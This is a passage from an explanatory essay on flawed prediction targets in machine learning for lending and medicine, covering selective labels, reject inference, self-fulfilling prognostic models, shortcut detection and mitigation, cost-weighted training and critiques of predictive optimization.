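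Tal separates this from label bias, which he defines more narrowly as a difference between the recorded labels and the real events they are meant to capture. Here, the death records were accurate. The problem also differs from using cost as a proxy for need, because death was the right kind of outcome but was observed under the wrong conditions. Choosing another label therefore can't fully solve it. In a summary of the paper, Tal adds that better data tend to make the bias more pronounced, because the effect of the extra care is real.

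Tal argues that calling a model accurate because it predicts actual deaths confuses the label with the target. This is his answer to the objection that machine learning is only supposed to find associations in the world as it is. He compares the problem to measuring time. The official second is defined by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in a clock, calculate how the clock would behave at zero density, and include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to account similarly for the gap between actual and ideal conditions.

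The comparison is useful, but hospitals can't adjust care just to improve a prediction, as physicists can freely adjust their clocks. "The same care" also needs to specify which care, because a doctor choosing between home and intensive care needs to know the risk under both. A hospital that only wants to forecast next year's deaths, and doesn't plan to change its care, should use the 5% figure for patients with asthma.

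### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

Every patient in the pneumonia data had an outcome, if only for one kind of care, but a lender has no repayment outcomes for the people it rejected. This problem, called selective labels, can affect most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them and made 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers (16%) defaulted. If every applicant had received a loan, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, as far as these records show.

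A past approval rule can even reverse the relation between a feature and default. Suppose the hypothetical lender's loan officers had approved applicants who ran short of money in at least three months only if those applicants had just found a steady job. The officers asked about the job but never recorded the answer.

| Applicants | Number | Default rate if given a loan | Past decision |
|---|---|---|---|
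| Did not run short | 8,000 | 6.25% | Approved |
| Ran short, new job | 400 | 5% | Approved |
| Ran short, no new job | 1,600 | 30% | Rejected |

Among all applicants, 25% of those who ran short of money would default, four times the rate of the others. But among approved borrowers, only 5% of those who ran short defaulted, compared with 6.25% of the others. A model trained on these loans would learn that people who run short are slightly safer. If the lender then let the model approve applicants who ran short, a quarter of them would default. If the people with new jobs had defaulted at a rate of 6.25%, the difference between the two groups of borrowers would have disappeared instead of reversing.

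FICO, a credit-scoring company, reports such distortions in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*. FICO simulated a lender's approvals on credit bureau data so it could compare approved borrowers with all applicants. Default was less common among the approved borrowers, and the relation between features and default was often flatter and sometimes reversed. FICO sells a correction for this problem, so it has an interest in the result, but the mechanism doesn't depend on FICO's claims.

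### Reject inference

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main methods. The simplest uses a model trained on approved loans to predict the risk of each rejected applicant. It labels those with a risk above a cut-off as defaults and the rest as repaid, then trains a new model on all applicants. In the example, the first model gives the 1,600 rejected applicants a risk of 5%, so this method would probably label them all as repaid.

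Another method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. The 400 approved borrowers who ran short would each count as five people, so together they would represent all 2,000 people who ran short. But their default rate would still be 5%.

A third method, parcelling, groups applicants by predicted risk and lets the lender assume that rejected applicants default more often than approved ones in the same group. In the example, the lender could reach the correct estimate of 30% by assuming a rate six times as high, but would get 7.5% by assuming one and a half times as high. The lender has no evidence in its records for choosing one multiplier over the other.

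The first two methods assume that outcomes are missing at random, which means

P(approved | X, Y) = P(approved | X)

In words, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval doesn't depend on whether they would repay. This assumption is plausible if the lender always followed a documented score and nobody overrode it. It fails in the example because the officers used information about jobs that also predicted repayment. The lender can't test the assumption on its own data, because Y is missing for everyone it rejected. Some statistical models allow for unrecorded reasons for approval by modelling approval and repayment together, but they need other assumptions instead, such as errors that follow a bell-shaped distribution.

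Diagnostic tests in hospitals have the same problem, because only patients whom doctors choose to test have a result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict whether a test would find a blockage in emergency patients' arteries. Doctors could also see electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which the main model lacked. When the researchers added these for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had left untested. Doctors therefore had information showing that some of these patients were at lower risk than the main model predicted.

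Correcting for unrecorded reasons behind earlier decisions can also be inconclusive. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. A 2013 study used a statistical method to correct for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of the study's authors, re-examines that work and argues that the data can't identify what the correction is meant to correct for.

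Some developers use rejected applicants to check a model without noticing that the check is circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia that was trained only on approved applicants. The developers used it to score 264 rejected applicants, found none in the low-risk category, and concluded that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But the model had no data on how rejected applicants repay. Their scores show that they differed from the safest borrowers in the data, which isn't evidence that they would have defaulted.

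Kozodoi and colleagues had better evidence because a lender had approved some loans at random, so they could test reject inference on a representative sample of all applicants. They found that it had only modest potential to improve a model, even with their own, more cautious method. Correcting the evaluation was more promising, since tests on approved loans alone overestimate performance. They estimated that using their corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. The corrected evaluation only reduces the problem, because it needs prior information about how many rejected applicants would default.

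### Retraining on approved loans

The gap can grow when a lender retrains its model on the loans its previous model approved. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this with three datasets, from Taiwan, a Chinese lending platform and LendingClub. They started with a random group of customers and trained a model to predict who would repay. They then drew new applicants, added only those the model approved, and trained the next model on the enlarged group. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on every applicant, including those the lender would have rejected.

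The lender's model usually became slightly less accurate, but it approved a clearly larger share of the people who would repay (its recall). The share of approved people who repay (its precision) stayed the same or rose slightly. A lender that saw only these measures might conclude that its model was improving.

Much of the rise in recall comes from missing records. Suppose each group of applicants contains 800 people who would repay, and the model approves 700 of them, for a recall of 87.5%. The first group is fully recorded, but in later groups the 100 good applicants whom the model rejects never enter the data. After three groups, the records contain 2,100 good applicants whom the model approved and only 100 whom it rejected, so recall appears to be about 95% although it is still 87.5%. Scarone and Baeza-Yates call this problem survival bias, because only people who pass the lender's selection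 remain in the data.

The simulation's datasets contain only people who had received credit, so even the oracle had no data on applicants whom the original lenders rejected. The models were about 97% accurate on the LendingClub data, which is so high for predicting default that some features may have recorded events after the loan began. The counting problem doesn't depend on either limitation, but the size of the effect could be quite different at a real lender.

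Reject inference doesn't necessarily stop the process. *The Illusion of Improvement* tested several methods during repeated retraining and found that accuracy could rise while the models became worse at screening out defaulters. In *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, Scarone (2026) describes this as a failure in which strategies that worsen the selection bias score well on standard measures. As a check, he proposes controlled exploration, which collects evidence about applicants the model wouldn't usually approve instead of relying on statistical assumptions.

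### Correcting errors, treatment effects and selection together

Selective labels can occur alongside faulty ones, and an action can change how often the labels are wrong. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined cost as a proxy for medical need in the care-management data. Among patients who weren't in the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without it and failed to indicate it for 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. The programme may explain the difference, since closer supervision leads to more care and higher costs.

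Their method corrects for measurement error, the effects of treatment and selection together. For an action t, let α be the chance that the label is positive when the true outcome is negative, and β the chance that it is negative when the true outcome is positive. If p is the true risk under that action, the recorded risk is

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

and so

p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

For example, suppose 20% of patients without the programme have a recorded heart attack, α is 5% and β is 30%. The true risk is then 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. The method includes this correction in the loss function, so that minimising the loss on recorded labels also minimises the expected loss on true outcomes.

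It then corrects for who received the action, by giving each case the weight

w(X) = P(action t) / P(action t | X)

Suppose 30% of all patients joined a programme, but only 10% of those with high incomes. When the model learns about outcomes in the programme, each high-income participant counts three times, to represent similar patients who didn't join.

This works only if the records contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and each kind of person had some chance of receiving each action. The developer must also know or be able to estimate the error rates α and β for each action, which the basic version assumes are the same for everyone who received that action. To estimate them, the developer needs two outside facts, such as the true average risk and a group of people certain to have no risk.

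Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the truth. With 60,000 cases and the correct error rates, it was 73% to 75% accurate, close to the 77% of a model trained on true outcomes for the action in question. A model that made no corrections was 47% to 56% accurate, and one that had the true outcomes but ignored treatment was about 61% accurate. When the researchers had to estimate the error rates, their method's accuracy fell to 65% to 69%.

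They also used data from two real programmes, one for health insurance and one for job training, and added label errors themselves. The method did badly when they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, which was false in both datasets. It did well when they used the true average and assumed that some people had almost no risk.

Some of the hardest cases don't meet these conditions. If the lender never approved anyone who ran short and had no new job, no weighting of the other loans can make up for the missing ones. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the method can't estimate how they would have fared at home.

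### Predictions that change the next label

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome it was meant to forecast. Suppose a lender predicts that a borrower has a 25% risk of default and therefore charges higher interest. If the larger instalments raise the risk to 30%, the next model is trained on data reflecting that higher risk, which may lead the lender to charge even more.

In the asthma example, the feedback would have the opposite effect. After the hospital sent patients with asthma home, a quarter of them would die, and a retrained model would rate them as high-risk. The hospital would then send them back to intensive care, their death rate would fall to 5%, and the next model could repeat the original mistake of rating them as low-risk.

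van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a case in which the usual measures would not reveal the harm. A cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients whom it would have helped.

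Suppose half of the patients have each type of tumour, and the percentages below are the shares still alive after six months.

| Tumour | Predicted | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months for every 1,000 patients, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and withholding treatment from them made that ranking more accurate by widening the difference in death rates between the groups.

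van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this can happen in a simple setting. The old policy treats everyone or no one, and the new policy treats people whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The new model uses one feature with two values, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Under these conditions, the policy does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that it hurts. Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on the old policy and on whom the new one treats.

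| New policy treats | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

For example, suppose a hospital starts giving an effective heart drug to patients a model identifies as high-risk, none of whom received it before. Their risk falls closer to everyone else's, so patients become harder to rank by risk and the model's AUC drops. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, it would end a successful policy.

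A calibration check can't distinguish harm from benefit either. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and now only 20% survive, so the check would show that something had changed. But an effective drug for high-risk patients would also make the original predictions wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes didn't affect the outcome, so it is useless for choosing treatments.

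These proofs cover a narrow setting, since real doctors rarely treat everyone alike and real models use many features. But numerical experiments also produced harmful policies with a rising AUC, even without extreme treatment effects. The danger is realistic because doctors already use some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

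### Randomised approvals and treatments

A lender can collect the missing outcomes by making some decisions at random, and for the hypothetical lender this could be cheap. Suppose it earns £200 on each repaid loan and loses £600 on each default. It approves 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 1,600 who ran short and had no new job. About 30 default and 70 repay, so the experiment loses about £4,000. With 100 loans, the estimated default rate would usually fall between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to reject the model's figure of 5%. If the lender had trusted the model and approved all 1,600, it would have lost about £64,000.

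The experiment could also harm some borrowers. Thirty people would default on loans that the lender expected to go badly, and might face fees or a damaged credit record. The other 70 would get and repay loans that the lender would otherwise have refused. The lender could limit the harm by offering £200 instead of £1,000, but people may repay small loans at a different rate. It would also have to wait two years for the labels and repeat the experiment as applicants change.

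Randomising medical treatment can do far more harm. In the invented pneumonia data, sending 100 patients with asthma home would cause about 20 extra deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to get better data is usually unethical. Randomising is easier to justify when doctors don't know which treatment is better, or when there isn't enough for everyone. In 2008, for example, Oregon used a lottery to expand access to public health insurance, which produced the randomised health data that Guerdan and colleagues used.

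A hospital can also randomise access to the model instead of the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which some doctors or other caregivers, chosen at random, can use the model and others can't. Comparing the two groups' patients shows whether using the model improves outcomes, taking into account any effects on doctors' decisions. The comparison doesn't estimate the risk under each treatment for each kind of patient, so if outcomes don't improve, the trial may not show how to improve the model.

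Ordinary variation between decision-makers can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation, as it did when loan examiners at the British lender took applicants in rotation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the variation between emergency-room shifts in how many patients were tested for heart attack. Among patients their model rated high-risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points (32%) less likely to die in the following year. Across all patients, more testing had no statistically significant effect on health. Doctors were therefore missing some patients who needed a test, even though they had useful information that the model lacked.

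This comparison assumes that similar patients arrive on different shifts, and their recorded characteristics did look largely balanced. It also requires doctors on different shifts to make different choices. If doctors on every shift send every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, comparing shifts can't show what would happen to those patients at home.

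## Testing and repairing a prediction goal

The lender or the hospital could find many of these faults before anyone acts on a prediction. The usual held-out test would not reveal them, because its cases share the labels and shortcuts of the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that developers also use held-out data to choose between versions of a model, so a shortcut can influence which version they keep.

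### What other tests can detect

Suppose the lender's model uses the hour of application, and its label doesn't show the warehouse worker's hardship. Each test below can find at most one of these two faults.

| Test | Finds the use of the clock? | Finds the hidden hardship? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loans from the same years | No | No |
| Loans made after the adverts stopped | Yes | No |
| Survey asking borrowers whether they went without essentials | No | Yes |
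| Model that uses only the hour | Shows only that the hour predicts default | No |
| Changing the hour on an application | Yes | No |

Testing a model on data from another period or site can expose a signal whose link with the label has changed, as happened with the clock when the adverts stopped. A recession could also worsen the model's score, so a worse score doesn't identify the cause. The test won't expose a shortcut that works on both sets of data, as detecting chest tubes might at every hospital. The lender also has to wait two years for the new labels.

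To find a fault in the target, the lender needs a second label closer to the outcome of interest. It might ask 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of about 5% whether they had gone without food or heating to make a payment. If 40% of those who refinanced say yes, and only 4% of the others do, borrowers with the same predicted risk are having very different outcomes. The care-management researchers made this kind of comparison when they counted the illnesses of patients with equal cost scores. A few hundred answers can be enough for a test, even if they are far too few to train a model.

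A developer can also train a model on the suspected shortcut alone to see how much of a good score it could explain. In the mammogram study, a model trained only on the exam date outscored the network that used the images. That was a strong warning, but it couldn't prove that the network used the date, because a model may not use every available signal. A low score wouldn't rule out the shortcut either, since the signal might matter only in combination with others.

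The most direct way to test whether a model uses a signal is to change that signal and keep everything else the same. The lender can take an application sent at 2 a.m., change the time to 2 p.m., and run the model again. If the predicted risk drops from 25% to 6%, the model relies on the submission time.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this test for text classifiers. Some of the classifiers it tested judged whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on the data relies on the word. To find out, a language model first proposes suspicious patterns and writes short code to detect each one. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then select the patterns that reliably occur with a label. Next, a language model edits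 real examples to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and another language model checks the edits. If removing the pattern lowers the classifier's predicted probability for the associated label, the classifier was relying on that pattern.

BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both classifiers had learned from the same data. An audit of the data alone would have missed this difference. The method still depends on a person or language model proposing the right pattern. Edits can also leave traces of the signal. If the loan application records that the applicant came from a late-night advert, changing the hour won't remove that clue.

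### Penalties on suspect features

Once the lender knows that its model uses the hour, it can delete that input and retrain. A hospital can't so easily remove a scanner's traces from an X-ray. Researchers have therefore developed methods that keep the target but change how the model is trained.

One method, "right for the right reasons", requires people or software to mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter, such as the corner of an X-ray with a metal marker in it. Training then minimises

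ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ (mⱼ gⱼ)² + β Σ θₖ²

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, gⱼ is how quickly the prediction changes when input j changes slightly, and mⱼ is 1 if that input shouldn't matter and 0 if it should. The third term penalises all the model's weights, θₖ. The numbers λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) explains a weakness of this formula. The second term measures only how the prediction responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose a loan model's predicted risk jumps at midnight and drops at five in the morning. At 2 a.m. the prediction is flat, so g and the penalty are both about zero, even though the model depends heavily on the time of day. A strong penalty on all the weights would smooth out the jumps but also make it harder for the model to learn from core features.

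Their version penalises the largest value of g within a set range of the suspect input. A range of three hours around 2 a.m. would include the jump at midnight. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so they tested three approximations. Their approach made about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and could work with only a fifth of the training examples marked.

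In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examined a harder situation, in which the developer trusts some features but can't tell useful signals from shortcuts among the rest. The developer then penalises all the uncertain features together. Suppose cash flow and the clock agree for every past borrower, and the correct weights are 1 for cash flow and 0 for the clock. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the past loans equally well.

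An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. It is the same for every split of a total weight of 1 between the clock and cash flow, as long as neither weight is negative, so training may put all the weight on the clock. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and this sum is smallest when both weights are 0.5. That prevents the model from relying entirely on the clock, but it also leaves cash flow with only half the weight. Hong and colleagues call this loss of useful signal over-regularisation. Some methods try to avoid it by giving the largest penalties to features with the smallest estimated causal effects, but wrong estimates can make the model rely more on the shortcut.

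Hong and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that an L2 penalty can never increase the weight on a shortcut. In the earlier example of two correlated features, the spurious one had no weight until the penalty was added. The penalty guarantees only that the sum of the squared weights doesn't grow.

### Reweighting groups

A developer can make a shortcut less useful for prediction instead of penalising it. The lender could group its 100,000 past loans by application hour and outcome, then weight them so that the weighted default rate is 10% for both night and day applicants.

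| Group | Loans | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, not repaid | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| Night, repaid | 15,000 | 1.2 | 18,000 |
| Day, not repaid | 5,000 | 1.6 | 8,000 |
| Day, repaid | 75,000 | 0.96 | 72,000 |

In the weighted data, the hour doesn't predict default by itself, but it might still help in combination with another feature. The lender should check for this afterwards by changing the hour on some applications.

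Deep Feature Reweighting is a version of this for neural networks that takes little compute. It retrains only the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers extract, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed patterns to define the groups for a model that detects toxic comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic identities. The lowest accuracy was 70.1%, the same as in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups.

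Researchers often test these methods on data with many cases in which the shortcut misleads. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on images under harder conditions. They used little data, and a very strong shortcut was present in both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to choose a method's settings. Methods that use explanations of a model's predictions generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and another standard method, which trains the model to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of training cases to break the link between shortcut and label, worked most consistently. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

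The other four methods required group labels. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and the automated tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Small groups also make it hard to choose settings. If only five validation cases contradict the shortcut, one more mistake lowers accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points, so some settings can look best by chance.

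### Separating the shortcut from the disease

The third kind of repair changes what a network stores about each case. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Sex correctly predicted disease in 95% of their training images, because one sex nearly always had the disease and the other almost never did.

Each network summarised an image in four numbers. It predicted the disease from the first two, z₁, and the patient's sex from the other two, z₂. Training minimised

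prediction loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. The penalty therefore discourages the network from storing information about sex in the numbers it uses to predict disease.

The table shows results on images where sex and disease were unrelated, and on images where the training pattern was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified the patient's sex from z₁. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

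| Training | AUC, no link | AUC, reversed link | Sex identified from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalanced groups | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Separation alone barely helped. Adding it to rebalancing raised the AUC on the reversed images by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. But the disease numbers then contained much less information about the patient's sex, a difference the AUC didn't show. The benefit was clearer on eye scans with an artificial image pattern as the shortcut, where the combination raised the AUC on reversed images from 0.90 to 0.98.

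Measuring dependence by mutual information worked well on the X-rays without rebalancing (0.85 on reversed images), but took more training. To use any of these methods, researchers had to know the shortcut and have a label for it on every training image. The methods also helped mainly when the shortcut was very strong. In a test with handwritten digits, they made little difference until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of the relevant training cases.

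### Weighting the cost of errors

A developer may also change the loss function because some errors do more harm than others. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary check. Many developers therefore give pneumonia cases more weight in training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can produce worse results than training without the weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

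The researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. In one version of the training, they weighted the loss on pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as the loss on other images. In the other, they weighted all images equally and adjusted the predicted probabilities after training. They ran each version five times and evaluated both using the 99-to-1 weighted loss on test images.

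Later adjustment gave an average loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 from weighted training, even though weighted training was minimising that loss. The worst of the five adjusted runs (0.755) was better than the best weighted run (0.796).

The adjustment takes the predicted probability of each class, qₖ, and its weight, wₖ, and calculates

pₖ = wₖqₖ / Σ wⱼqⱼ

where Σ adds up the products for all classes. Take a patient with a 5% risk of pneumonia, and treat everything else as a single class. The adjusted prediction is

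(99 × 0.05) / (99 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 4.95 / 5.90 ≈ 0.84

The patient's risk is still 5%. Predicting 84% minimizes the expected loss when errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as errors on other cases. By the same formula, a risk of 1% becomes 50%, so a hospital that treats an adjusted figure above 50% as pneumonia will flag everyone whose real risk is above 1%.

#### Learning and choosing

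Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks: learning, which is working out from an X-ray how likely each disease is, and choosing, which is deciding what to predict given those probabilities. Weighted training handles choosing correctly, because the formula above gives the best prediction under the weighted loss, but it can weaken learning.

With weights of 99 to 1, a real risk of 20% becomes a prediction of 96%, a risk of 50% becomes 99%, and a risk of 80% becomes 99.7%. Patients with very different risks therefore get almost the same prediction. Suppose a network can't yet distinguish patients with a 20% risk from an equal number with an 80% risk, and treats them all as having a 50% risk. Learning to tell them apart would reduce the ordinary cross-entropy loss by 28%, but the weighted loss by only 15%. Gradient descent follows reductions in the loss, so the weighting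 may give the network a weaker push to learn the difference.

Autor and colleagues use the division into two steps as a model of what training rewards, but the networks don't necessarily work that way. They acknowledge that weighting can strengthen learning instead of weakening it when risks are very low. Only about 0.3% of the training images had a pneumonia label, so many of the risks must have been very low, which makes the explanation less certain than the result.

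#### Limits of the result

Later adjustment also gave a lower average loss for three other chest diseases and two sets of everyday photographs. The loss was also lower when the weights balanced common and rare diseases instead of reflecting how serious each error was (0.696 against 0.723). But the classifications themselves improved less. On a score that gives extra weight to correctly identified pneumonia, the average rose from 0.292 to 0.309, and for two of the other diseases it didn't change. In earlier work, three of the researchers had found only a small effect when the network simply classified patients as having pneumonia or not.

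Weighted training still did better than unweighted training with unadjusted predictions. A hospital that drops the weights therefore has to apply the formula, which works only if the network's probabilities are accurate. If a patient's risk is 1% and the network predicts 5%, the adjusted figure will be 84% instead of 50%.

The experiments didn't test the networks on data from a different source, so they are not evidence against reweighting groups to suppress a shortcut. Reweighting may make a model worse on past data so that it works better on new data.

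If the lender earns £200 on a repaid loan and loses £600 on a default, it breaks even at a default risk of 25%. It can train the model without weights and approve applicants whose predicted risk is below 25%. If its costs change, it can move the cut-off without retraining.

### Rewriting the lender's goal

Changing the cut-off makes better use of the prediction, but the model still predicts 90 days of arrears. To repair the goal, the lender can choose a better label, as the care-management researchers did when they replaced cost, or predict several outcomes separately. It can also write down what the prediction is for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagram that connects an organisation's resources and activities to its short-term results and ultimate goals, and the lender could draw up a similar statement before training.

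| Part of the goal | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not stated | Lend to people who can repay without going short of essentials |
| Target variables | 90 days of arrears | 90 days of arrears; any refinancing; going without food, heating or rent money to pay, from a survey of randomly chosen borrowers |
| Horizon | Two years | Two years, using only loans made at least two years before the records end |
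| Permitted signals | Anything on file | Income, debts, living costs, cash flow and past payments |
| Intended action | Not stated | Approve, offer smaller instalments, or refuse |

The new targets distinguish the teacher from the warehouse worker. The list of signals excludes the clock. Because of the stated action, the lender must estimate the risk at each instalment size, so it has to offer different instalments to similar people, ideally at random.

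It makes sense to predict the three outcomes separately. A single label for failure would not distinguish the decorator who paid late from the warehouse worker who went hungry. With separate predictions, the lender might offer someone like the decorator a flexible due date and someone like the warehouse worker a smaller instalment. Somebody still has to decide how much hardship is acceptable in return for approving more people, because no training procedure can determine that.

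The rewritten goal also has gaps. The decorator still counts as a failure on arrears, and no target records what he gained from the loan. The lender could ask about his income, but it would never observe what he would have earned without the loan. The borrowers in the most trouble may not answer the survey, or may hide their hardship because they fear the lender will refuse them next time. Staff could also keep a refinanced loan out of the second target by calling it a "payment holiday".

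Even the permitted signals can reintroduce information about the time of day. A year of bank transactions may include the time of each purchase, and a model could use those times to infer who is usually awake at night. The lender can reduce this risk by giving the model a few totals, such as the number of months in which money ran short, instead of the raw transactions.

None of the targets covers people the lender refuses. If the lender turns the warehouse worker away, she may lose her home over the rent arrears or borrow from a more expensive lender. The model's records would contain neither outcome, and the first lender's results might look better without her.

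### Decisions without individual predictions

The rewritten goal still assumes that the lender should decide by predicting what each applicant will do. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) challenge that assumption in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The term excludes traffic forecasts, which aren't about individuals, and hand-written rules for welfare benefits.

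In one thought experiment, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to be strong predictors, so some families move to get their children a licence. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to appeal against.

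Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages for real examples and chose eight to study closely. Five of their seven objections are familiar from lending and health care: predictions that don't support the decision, wrong targets, new cases that differ from old ones, unequal errors between groups, and people who change their behaviour to suit the model. The other two are that social outcomes are hard to predict and that people may have no effective way to challenge a decision.

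They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. One of the eight cases was the credit model of Upstart, an American online lender. For this model, they found direct evidence only for the objection about the difficulty of prediction, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other six.

*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that developers can't remove these problems by redesigning a system without losing what made it attractive. For example, an effective appeal requires someone to explain the model, check the applicant's data and review the decision, which takes staff time that automation was supposed to save. The paper's project page cites Upstart's claim that it fully automates more than 75% of its loan decisions.

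Their draft therefore proposes requiring developers to justify each system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the published version (2024) says they fail on their own terms. The standard would be stricter for governments, for severe consequences, and for decisions that leave people with no alternative. A lender with many competitors would therefore have less to justify than a court that detains people before trial.

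They suggest alternatives such as simpler rules, more resources so that fewer people miss out, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery is easier to defend when nobody can reliably predict who will do best. It suits lending less well, because a lender has no fixed number of loans to give out. However, randomly approving some applicants near the cut-off would show whether some people the lender would otherwise have rejected repay their loans.

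In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht replies to a book by Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the four critics, that makes a similar case. He argues that human decision-makers are also biased and inconsistent, and that applicants game interviews as well as algorithms. For example, a friend of his with perfect eyesight wore glasses to a job interview to look cleverer. He also argues that algorithms are easier to repair, and cites the care-management score. Researchers found bias in that score and, he writes, effectively eliminated it. The repair left some of the bias in place, but measuring or correcting the judgement of thousands of doctors so precisely would be difficult.

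Wang and colleagues accept much of this, describing human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Some of Inzlicht's best evidence also fits their alternatives, because he relies partly on research showing that simple scoring rules do better than intuition. His own example, a points system for graduate admissions with weights that people choose in advance, isn't predictive optimization, because nobody trains the rule to predict an outcome. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

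For any particular decision, the important comparison is between the model and the method that would replace it. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, make this comparison part of their approach, and they collect mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the extra advice may have mattered more than the predictions. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. In another trial, caseworkers who received a tool's recommendations for helping unemployed people largely ignored them.

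The lender could run its own comparison by randomly assigning applicants either to the model or to a fixed affordability rule, such as requiring that they have £150 a month left after essentials and debts. After two years, it could compare both hardship and default, and survey the people it refused. If the fixed rule did nearly as well, its advantage would be that refused applicants could check the decision themselves.
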